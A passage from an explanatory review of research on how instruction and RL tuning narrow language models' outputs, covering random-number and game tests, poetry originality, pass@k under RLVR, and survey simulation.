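On such tasks, the argument that tuning removes only bad answers depends on other language models as graders. These graders, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1-mini, are themselves tuned. If they share the typicality bias of human raters, they will give good answers lower scores for being unusual, and the filter will discard the same good answers that tuning may have removed.

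A few such mistakes can change the result. If the grader wrongly rejected two of the base model's answers in the ten-answer example, the base model would have five good distinct answers to the tuned model's four, and the ranking would reverse again. Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge both the quality and the similarity of stories, so a single quirk of the grader could distort both parts of the score.

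This doesn't overturn the whole finding. Lake and colleagues read a small sample of the answers themselves and generally agreed with GPT-4's ordering. Preference-tuned models also came out ahead on the programming test, which doesn't involve taste. But even a function that ignores its input and returns the number 1 counts as valid on that test, so the result supports the claim that tuned models produce more distinct programs that run, not that they produce more distinct programs anyone would want.

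### A list is not a set of independent answers

Overton pluralism serves a single reader well, but some uses need answers that vary between samples. If a thousand students ask for an essay topic and each receives the same balanced list of five, the whole class has only five topics to choose from. If a varied model instead gave each student one topic, sampled independently, the class might see hundreds.

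Sampling several answers and taking the most common one can also improve accuracy, provided the errors differ. Karouzos and colleagues did this on GSM8K with 16 final answers per problem. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% for the base model, but only from 93.0% to 93.4% for Think. Sixteen samples from Think therefore gave little more information than one, but Think was still far more accurate, so the base model's variety was no reason to prefer it for this task.

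A list also loses information about frequency. If a base model answers "yes" to a contested question seven times in ten and "no" three times, the split may reflect how common each view is in its training text. If a tuned model explains both sides every time, its answers don't show how common each view is unless they include an estimate.

Finally, a list depends on a judgement about which views are reasonable enough to include, and a consistent model applies the same judgement for every user. Lake and colleagues found no sign in their two question sets that tuning had systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they caution against assuming the same in higher-stakes settings.

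## Head-to-head tests on random choice, games and poetry

Some tasks require answers that are hard to predict, so a model that always gives the same answer will fail them, even if that answer is sensible. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested base and tuned models on three such tasks: picking random numbers, playing games against an opponent who exploits patterns, and writing original poems.

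They compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of it. Three come from the Tulu 3 recipe: one after SFT, one after DPO, and one after the final reinforcement learning stage. The fourth is Meta's own Instruct model. Because all four start from the same base model, the comparison is cleaner than one between unrelated products. But the tuned models received requests in a chat template, while the base model received plain text, sometimes reworded to suit it. Yun and colleagues found that a template can narrow a model's answers by itself, so part of any gap may come from the format.

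### Random numbers

West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread, with a mild bias toward 7. All the tuned models gave 7 much more often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a chi-squared measure, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. The SFT version was the least affected. People also tend to say 7 when asked for a random number, so the bias probably comes from human text.

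Every 70-billion-parameter model, including the base model, was further from an even spread than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. West and Potts also raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the tuned models' numbers were still less even than the base model's. Much of the extra probability went to outputs that weren't valid answers.

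When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the overall counts became much more even, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tulu versions were closer to uniform than the base model. But the tuned models' sequences still weren't random, because they repeated numbers too rarely. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain about 3.2 repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as random ones do, while every tuned model's most often had none. Anyone who had seen the first nine numbers of a sequence without repeats could narrow the tenth to two.

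### Games against an opponent who knows the odds

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player chooses rock half the time, scissors 30% of the time and paper 20%. An opponent who knows these odds will always play paper. The player then wins 30% of rounds, with scissors, and loses 50%, with rock, for a net score of −20 per 100 rounds. If the player chooses each move a third of the time, every reply wins, loses and ties equally often, so knowing the odds doesn't help the opponent. Game theorists call a random choice with set odds a mixed strategy.

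West and Potts had each model play against a program that read the model's next-token probabilities before each round. In rock-paper-scissors, the program countered the model's most probable move. In hide-and-seek, it searched whichever of the seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose. The table shows each model's net score, which is the percentage of rounds it won minus the percentage it lost. A player who hid at random would win six rounds in seven, for a net score of 71.4.

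| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

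The base model did best in every column. The program found the 70-billion-parameter base model in 24.5% of hide-and-seek rounds and Llama-Instruct of the same size in 69%. In rock-paper-scissors, the base models' most probable move usually had a probability of about 0.5, while the larger Llama-Instruct was sometimes almost certain to make a particular move. The tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models didn't consistently show.

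These scores overstate the danger from an ordinary opponent, who can't see a model's probabilities and would have to estimate them from its past moves. The base model also did much worse than a random player, which can be programmed in a few lines, so the results don't give anyone a reason to use a base model for either game. They are useful because they show how far tuning can concentrate a model's choices even when the task calls for spreading them out.

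West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on a popular leaderboard of standard tests tended to do worse on these tasks, and they suggest there may be a fundamental trade-off. The evidence is limited, because all the models share one base and much of the pattern just reflects the difference between the base and tuned versions.

### Describing the odds without following them

Tuned models often fail to choose at random even when they can state the right odds. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o different target odds and called it 200 times for each target. When each number from 1 to 5 was supposed to be equally likely, the model gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, it answered A every time. Swapping the percentages changed its answer to B in every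 call, so the instruction did affect the answer.

Jang and colleagues scored the results by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For a 70/30 target, always answering A gives a distance of 0.3. Across five targets, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. It fell to 0.03 when the model wrote a list of 20 draws in one call, or when it stated the probabilities and a program made the draws. The lists weren't really random, though, because their values came in almost the same order every time, and for a fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails.

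Step-by-step instructions didn't help much. In one version, GPT-4o had to pick a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. In 200 attempts, its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

A higher temperature couldn't fix this either. For the 70/30 target, the log-odds in favour of A were about 14.75, when the correct value is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Temperature divides the log-odds, so it would have to be about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

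To see whether tuning was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised only, so RLHF isn't necessary for the effect. In OLMo 2, the distance rose at every stage of tuning, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Not all further training increases the distance, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than the original base model's.

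The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, which could have favoured the base models. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by using the same prompt throughout. They took the difference between the tuned and base weights of Qwen2.5 and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.291 with half and 0.459 with all of it, so most of the effect comes from the weights rather than the prompt.

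Even so, all three base models missed the two hardest targets by a wide margin. Tuning made Llama 3.1 worse at following the target odds but not at stating them. Both versions could state the odds fairly accurately, and the tuned version was slightly better at it on average.

### Newer models and random-number tools

Some newer models repeat a single number less often than GPT-4o. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, whereas GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 statistical distributions. With 1,000 separate calls for each distribution, ten of the models failed on all 15. A sample that large can reveal even small errors, but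 some were big enough to matter in practice. When asked to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer in a random position, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 54.6% of the time.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that guards four servers but can inspect only one at a time. An attacker who has watched the model's past choices attacks the server it inspects least. The model's best strategy is to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which lets 75% of attacks succeed. The prompt told the models to give every server an equal chance, but three recent Gemini models inspected at least one server so rarely that 96.6% to 99.9% of attacks would succeed.

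These tests of newer models don't include their base versions, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from tuning. Gu and colleagues did compare smaller models with their base versions, using the probabilities each model gave the digits 0 to 9 when asked to pick one at random. The tuned Qwen3-8B gave its most likely digit a probability of 66%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 69% and 14%.

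Models can get random numbers from a program, and West and Potts acknowledge that such tools limit the direct importance of their number test. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured how much a tool helps. Six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had to choose between two options with stated odds. Without a tool, their choices missed the odds by 15 to 19 percentage points on average. Using a tool reduced the error to 1 to 3 points, about what chance alone would produce.

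The tool was less effective in a game where the models had to work out the odds themselves. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match the other player, who chooses Left or Right. Row's prize for matching on Top and Left is k times a base amount, and Foster varied k from 2 to 8. Row should choose Top half the time whatever k is, even though a bigger prize makes Top more tempting. The other player's prizes don't depend on k, and that player could gain by exploiting any other split.

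Without the tool, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time when k was 8. In an earlier experiment with prizes in the same proportions, 96% of people chose Top. In many replies, the models calculated the right odds and then picked one option anyway, a pattern that *Failure to Mix* (2025) also found. When the models had the tool, Foster detected no profit for an informed opponent against Haiku or Luna, but such an opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% against the other four, mainly because some models stopped using the tool when it mattered most. Gemini used it in every decision when k was 2 but in only 38% when k was 8.

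A tool can also fail less visibly. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, but the program restarted for each call, apparently with the same seed (starting value), so it kept producing the same "random" numbers. Telling the models to take the seed from the clock fixed this for the newer ones. Prompting methods such as *String Seed of Thought* (2025) can also make choices less predictable. But when a developer knows the options and the odds, it is simplest to have ordinary software make the draw and give the model the result.

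West and Potts suggest that weaker play in such games may be good for safety, because mixed strategies are mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. This protection looks weak, since two of Foster's models showed no detectable weakness once they had a random-number tool. Predictability can also make a system less safe, as it does for the model guarding the servers.

### Original poems and pleasant poems

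A random-number tool is less help with creative writing, because there is no list of good poems to draw from. West and Potts asked the larger models for four-line poems on everyday topics, then compared the base model, Llama-Instruct and full Tulu on four of those topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). They randomly chose five poems per model for each topic. People saw the poems in pairs and judged which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. Each question was a separate contest on each topic, which made 12 contests of 15 poems and 60 comparisons each, or 720 comparisons in total.

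| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Full Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Preference rankings had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness rankings and −0.08 with originality rankings. If the raters used for preference tuning have similar tastes, tuning will reward pleasant poems and give little or no reward for original ones. This differs from the typicality bias that Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe, in which raters prefer familiar text among equally good answers. Here the raters recognised which poems were original but didn't especially like them. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of only 10.5 out of 15, even though one of them won a contest.

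For example, all five of Llama-Instruct's poems on sleep begin with "Softly", four with "Softly darkness". The base model's poems include one that resembles a prayer and one that calls sleep "a temporary death". Its poem that won for originality begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", which sounds more like an imitation of nineteenth-century verse than something new. Ten of the 15 poems in each contest came from tuned models, so raters may partly have rewarded a poem for being unlike the others. A poem the base model had copied from its training data could also have seemed original to them.

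Each contest had only 60 comparisons among 15 poems, with each poem appearing in eight on average, so the rankings within a contest are rough. If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four contests by chance about once in 81 times, so the originality result is fairly convincing for these models and topics. The preference wins of one, one and two are too close to rank the models on preference. A model also wins a contest with its best poem, so the results are more relevant to an editor who can choose among many drafts than to a reader who gets only one.

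### Unpredictable writing and good writing

More recent studies compare longer pieces of writing. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base and tuned models the same openings from human texts, including fiction, essays and news articles. They measured how much of each continuation was made up of word sequences that also appear in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, the human continuations overlapped most with the collection and the tuned models' least. Pangram, the most accurate of the AI detectors they tried, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'.

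So base models write more like people do, but that doesn't mean they are more original. Longer runs of words from existing text suggest less originality, if anything. For the detector test, the researchers filtered out broken base-model texts and used another model to choose sound ones, so the 9.2% doesn't describe a base model's typical output.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how predictable stories were to a separate base model. Stories by tuned versions of OLMo 2 were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. Most of the drop came at the SFT stage. They planned to test whether model judges prefer the more predictable of two equally good stories, but they couldn't produce suitable pairs, so they never ran the test. When they raised the tuned Zephyr's temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, the stories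 became less predictable but also less coherent, such as one in which a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries".

To check the quality of the pairs, the two researchers read eight of them without knowing how each story had been made. They judged the more predictable story more creative in six. The sample is tiny and all the stories came from a tuned model, so this doesn't contradict the poetry result, but it does show that unpredictability alone is a poor substitute for a reader's judgement of originality.

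Using models as judges would make a larger contest cheaper, but small models may be unsuitable. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked seven models, two base and five tuned, to choose between a story and the same words in random order. When asked which was more creative, both base models usually chose the real story, but all five tuned models failed the test, and one picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. All seven passed when asked which was better. Tuning also barely increased the judges' preference for predictable stories, which is mildly reassuring for studies that use models to grade story quality. A larger test of originality would still need human readers, or at least judges that can tell an original story from a scrambled one.

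## Tests with many attempts at one problem

Varied attempts can help a model solve a mathematics problem even if the problem has only one right answer. A person or a program can give the model the same problem many times and keep any answer that passes a check. The extra attempts help only if they differ, because a model that repeats its first mistake will fail every time.

### Pass@k and majority voting

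Researchers measure the benefit of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model's test score is its average over all the problems. Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model has a 20% chance of solving each one per attempt, while a tuned model has a 95% chance on seven of them and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 20% and the tuned model 66.5%. With sixteen attempts, the base model scores about 97% and the tuned model 70%. The base model scores higher from the sixth attempt onward.

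In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average.

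Pass@k gives full credit for one right answer among many wrong ones, so it is a practical measure only if something can pick out the right one, such as tests for a computer program. Majority voting needs no such check because it takes the most common final answer, which can be right even when most attempts are wrong. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are right and the rest are spread over many different wrong answers, the right answer will usually be the most common.

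Extra votes make a model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct, so voting lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote among three attempts is right 35% of the time, and a vote among fifteen is right only 21% of the time.

### Base models at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same kind of crossover in real models. They compared models trained with RLVR with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual problems. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points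 higher than its RLVR version at 128 attempts.

They also followed one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a training run. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics tests.

| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
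| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement at one attempt came in the first 150 steps, when the score at 256 attempts fell little or not at all. The next 300 steps added 2 or 3 points at one attempt but lowered the Omni-MATH score at 256 attempts by 4 points. So the results don't fully support Yue and colleagues' claim that base models consistently win at large k, but they show that long training can be a poor choice for someone who can make many attempts.

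Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On the only two problems they checked, they also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RLVR model's solutions. Raising the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap. Distillation, which is supervised training on a stronger model's solutions, did raise scores at every k.

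Supervised training can also lower pass@k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on school mathematics for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. With a larger model, pass@k rose more slowly instead of falling. These results compare early and late stages of SFT, so they show how continuing SFT affects pass@k, not the whole difference from a base model.

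Dang and colleagues point out that pass@k depends on how evenly a model's successes are spread over the problems. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt and a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest both score 50% with one attempt. With two attempts, the first scores 75% and the second still scores 50%. SFT moved their models towards the second pattern.

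*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of pass@k after reinforcement learning. But it tested only up to ten attempts, usually fewer than base models needed to overtake the tuned models in Yue and colleagues' tests.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and with enough attempts this becomes likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

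Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, as judged by a language model. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR version. On final answers alone, the base model caught up as usual. When the reasoning also had to be right, the RLVR version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every number of attempts up to 1,024. It had little or no advantage on three other tests, which Wen and colleagues attribute partly to easy problems and partly to a mismatch between the tests and the training data.

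Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand. Among the hardest problems that their base model solved, 24 of 25 from GSM8K and 5 of 6 from AIME had at least one sound solution, excluding one unclear AIME case. They saw the same crossover on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, although those comparisons started from tuned models. So lucky guesses probably inflate base models' scores on AIME at very large k, but they don't explain the whole pattern. The automatic judge may also have marked down correct base-model solutions that skipped steps.

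### Problems the base model did not solve

In theory, RLVR with a KL penalty should raise pass@k for every k, because the optimum makes correct answers more probable on every problem the reference model can sometimes solve. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses seen in practice to the small number of attempts per problem during training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing useful from that group. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same weights and may eliminate the rare solution before the model is ever rewarded for it. In Zhou's experiments, the losses were concentrated on problems that the base model had a low but not negligible chance of solving.

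Other experiments suggest that RLVR teaches a model to solve some problems but makes it unable to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, its average score on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

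Chen and colleagues argue that most of this training is wasted if the goal is high pass@256. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is already almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts, so further training on it can only narrow the model's outputs. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both hard tests.

A training method built on this idea matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on three tests. On the 2025 AIME, it raised the score from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Some of the newly solved problems may have been solved by luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time.

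*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. In each of three rounds, the researchers found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But some of the new ideas came from the teacher, and several of the starting models were already tuned, so this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce such a gain in a base model.

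Some evidence also favors longer training. Wen and colleagues cite *ProRL*, which found new reasoning patterns after prolonged reinforcement learning but also some loss of pass@k, and *AceReason-Nemotron*, which reported higher pass@k up to 1,024 attempts.

### Solutions the model no longer starts

A lower pass@k doesn't necessarily mean a model has lost the ability to finish a solution. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure what share of them the model found in 320 attempts. That share fell from 34% early in RLVR to 11% at the end.

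Most of the narrowing happened at the first move. The trained model had almost stopped using some opening moves, though it could still carry out many of the solutions that began with them. It completed a valid solution with a given one of these openings in 1.8% of attempts, and in 21.2% when the researchers wrote the opening for it, such as "4 ×".

On this test, a lightly trained model was the most useful for search. After 50 training steps, the model solved 60% of the puzzles within 256 attempts, compared with 39% after 275 steps and 23% for the untrained base model. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format.

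### The dispute in 2026

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that ordinary RLVR often lowers pass@k at large k. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) call the loss frequent and propose a different penalty to prevent it. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the loss depends on which problems developers train on and for how long, so it doesn't look inevitable.

Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR creates new abilities. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one camp that thinks RLVR only selects among solutions the base model already has, and another that thinks it can add new ones, given new tasks and enough training. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supported the first camp, concluding that RLVR changes a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

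Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to solve a problem. A base model gives almost any solution some tiny probability, so the answer depends on how many attempts one allows. Making a solution a million times more likely is a new ability for practical purposes, even if not in the strict sense. The experiments here used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do in larger ones.

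### Voting with Olmo 3

In the GSM8K test described earlier, voting among 16 answers added 24 points to the base model's score and only 0.4 to Think's, although Think stayed well ahead. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its nearly identical answers. Think also had little room to improve, because the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts was only 94% to 97% across all the models. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because Think without its written reasoning and an RL-Zero model both scored about 49% on one attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for Think. Variety therefore seems to make voting more useful when single-attempt accuracy is equal.

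On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often a popular misconception. The base model fell from 10.0% to 8.6% and Think from 8.6% to 6.9%. Karouzos and colleagues say that a loss of diversity amplifies such errors. But Instruct, whose answers also vary little, lost only 0.1 points, while the more varied RL-Zero models lost between 0.9 and 4.0.

The next table shows the chance of a right answer in one attempt and in 16.

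| Task | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Algebra | 50.0% → 75.6% | 70.8% → 81.2% | 76.8% → 78.8% |
| MBPP (code) | 23.9% → 54.0% | 37.8% → 53.2% | 44.1% → 58.0% |
| HumanEval (code) | 1.6% → 14.0% | 81.2% → 98.2% | 87.7% → 95.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.0% → 28.5% | 8.1% → 19.6% | 8.6% → 19.3% |

The base model gained more from extra attempts than Think did on all four tasks, but after 16 attempts it was ahead only on TruthfulQA, where it had already led after one. It might have overtaken Think on other tasks with hundreds of attempts.

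### Search, further training and direct use

These results give a developer a reason to keep a base model alongside the tuned model for search, provided that a program can check the answers and each attempt takes little compute. In the ten-problem example, a developer could try the tuned model a few times on each problem and then give the base model 16 attempts at any problems the tuned model didn't solve. This would solve about 9.9 problems on average. It also makes sense to keep versions saved early in tuning, since they may work even better, as one did on the Countdown puzzles.

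The case for keeping a base model for further training is stronger, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model sometimes produces. Dang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better from an early SFT version than from the final one, even though the final version started out more accurate. Keeping the base model also lets a developer start again with a better training method, without having to recover rare solutions that the finished model may have lost.

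On these tests of mathematics and code, the tuned model is clearly the better choice for someone who wants a single answer and can't check it.

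## Tests of how well each kind of model predicts people

Surveys and behavioural experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models answer in place of people. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) suggest using models to test a survey before running it, for example to find groups that need a larger sample, but not to replace the human respondents. Other researchers use models in place of human players in economic games. For both uses, the model should reproduce what people do, including choices that a good assistant would never recommend.

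A model that simulates a survey also has to reproduce how much people differ. Suppose 60% of people approve of a policy and 40% disapprove. A model that answers "approve" for every simulated respondent matches 60% of the real ones, but its poll shows unanimous support. A model that answers "approve" at random 60% of the time produces the right poll, but matches only 52% of respondents on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Getting more individuals right can therefore make the poll worse. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that some changes to prompts have this effect.

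### Opinion polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It used 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans, and compared each model's probabilities for the answer options with the shares of people who chose them. OpenAI's tuned models matched the public less well than its base models did. The RLHF model text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, and it put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups. Telling a model which group to imitate improved the match only modestly.

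AI21's tuned model matched public opinion about as well as its base version, so tuning didn't always worsen the match. The OpenAI comparison is also inexact, because Santurkar and colleagues didn't test code-davinci-002, the base model related to text-davinci-003.

Suh and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones, so mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "very unlikely". The table shows the average distance from the answers of 22 groups of Americans on two surveys; lower is better.

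| Source of answers | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over all options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Tuned model | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model after training on surveys | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Tuned model after training on surveys | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The base model predicted answers much better than the tuned one, but only slightly better than spreading probability evenly across the options. It led mostly because the tuned model often put high probability on a single letter, such as A. The base model also did not adjust its answers sensibly when the prompt gave the respondent's level of education. A base model may therefore match a poll more closely only because its wrong predictions are less confident.

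Training on survey results helped much more than switching between the base and tuned models without that training. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,229 other Pew questions, with a loss that penalised any gap between the model's probabilities and a group's actual answers. Across four base models, this cut the distance between predicted and actual answers on the Pew test by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt, according to their table, though the paper's headline figure is 46%. The improvement carried over to age groups that were missing from the training data. After this training, the tuned model nearly matched the base model on the Pew questions but stayed behind on the General Social Survey. The base model therefore looks like a slightly better starting point, though this comparison covers only one pair of small models.

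### Sampling answers or asking for percentages

These studies read the models' probabilities directly. A researcher can also sample one answer per simulated person and pool the answers, or ask a model to estimate the percentages for the whole group.

Jang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o could state odds it couldn't follow, also found that it estimated the spread of people's opinions better than it reproduced that spread by answering as individuals. They described 100 people to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had it answer 100 Pew questions as each of them. When they repeated some of the questions 50 times, 57% of the combinations of person and question got the same answer every time. Each description fits many people who would disagree with one another, even if each of them might answer that consistently. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of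 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o was asked directly for the percentages. Shuffling the options and rewording the questions cut the pooled error by 21%, which still left it well above 0.22.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (*Emulate or Estimate?*, 2026) tried both methods on three matched pairs of models. They used 59 Pew questions on economics, asked about the general public and about six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. For the sampled answers, the models replied in free text as interviewees, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance, on a different scale from the one Suh and colleagues used. An even spread of answers across the categories scores 0.582.

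| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, tuned | Percentages, base | Percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were clearly better at producing individual answers, even though the tuned models ran at a temperature of 1.5 to increase their variety. Tuned models were better at estimating percentages, except in the smallest pair, which tied. Claude Opus 4.6, a large tuned model, had the best result overall, scoring 0.267 with its estimated percentages. When measured by total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options, the base models' sampled answers beat an even spread in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

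The base models also understated differences between groups, at about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models exaggerated them to about twice their real size. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model answers as an assistant playing a Republican, for example, and produces a stereotype. They acknowledge that tuning might simply have made the answers less varied, without any role-playing.

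So for someone who needs only the percentages, a large tuned model is usually the better choice. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *SimBench*, which tested 45 models on 20 datasets covering opinions, moral dilemmas, personality tests and risky choices. A score of 0 means a model predicts no better than assuming an even spread of answers, and 100 is a perfect match. They read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models for percentages, because tuned models did much better that way. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13 as a base model and 28 after tuning. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41, while some small tuned models scored below 0.

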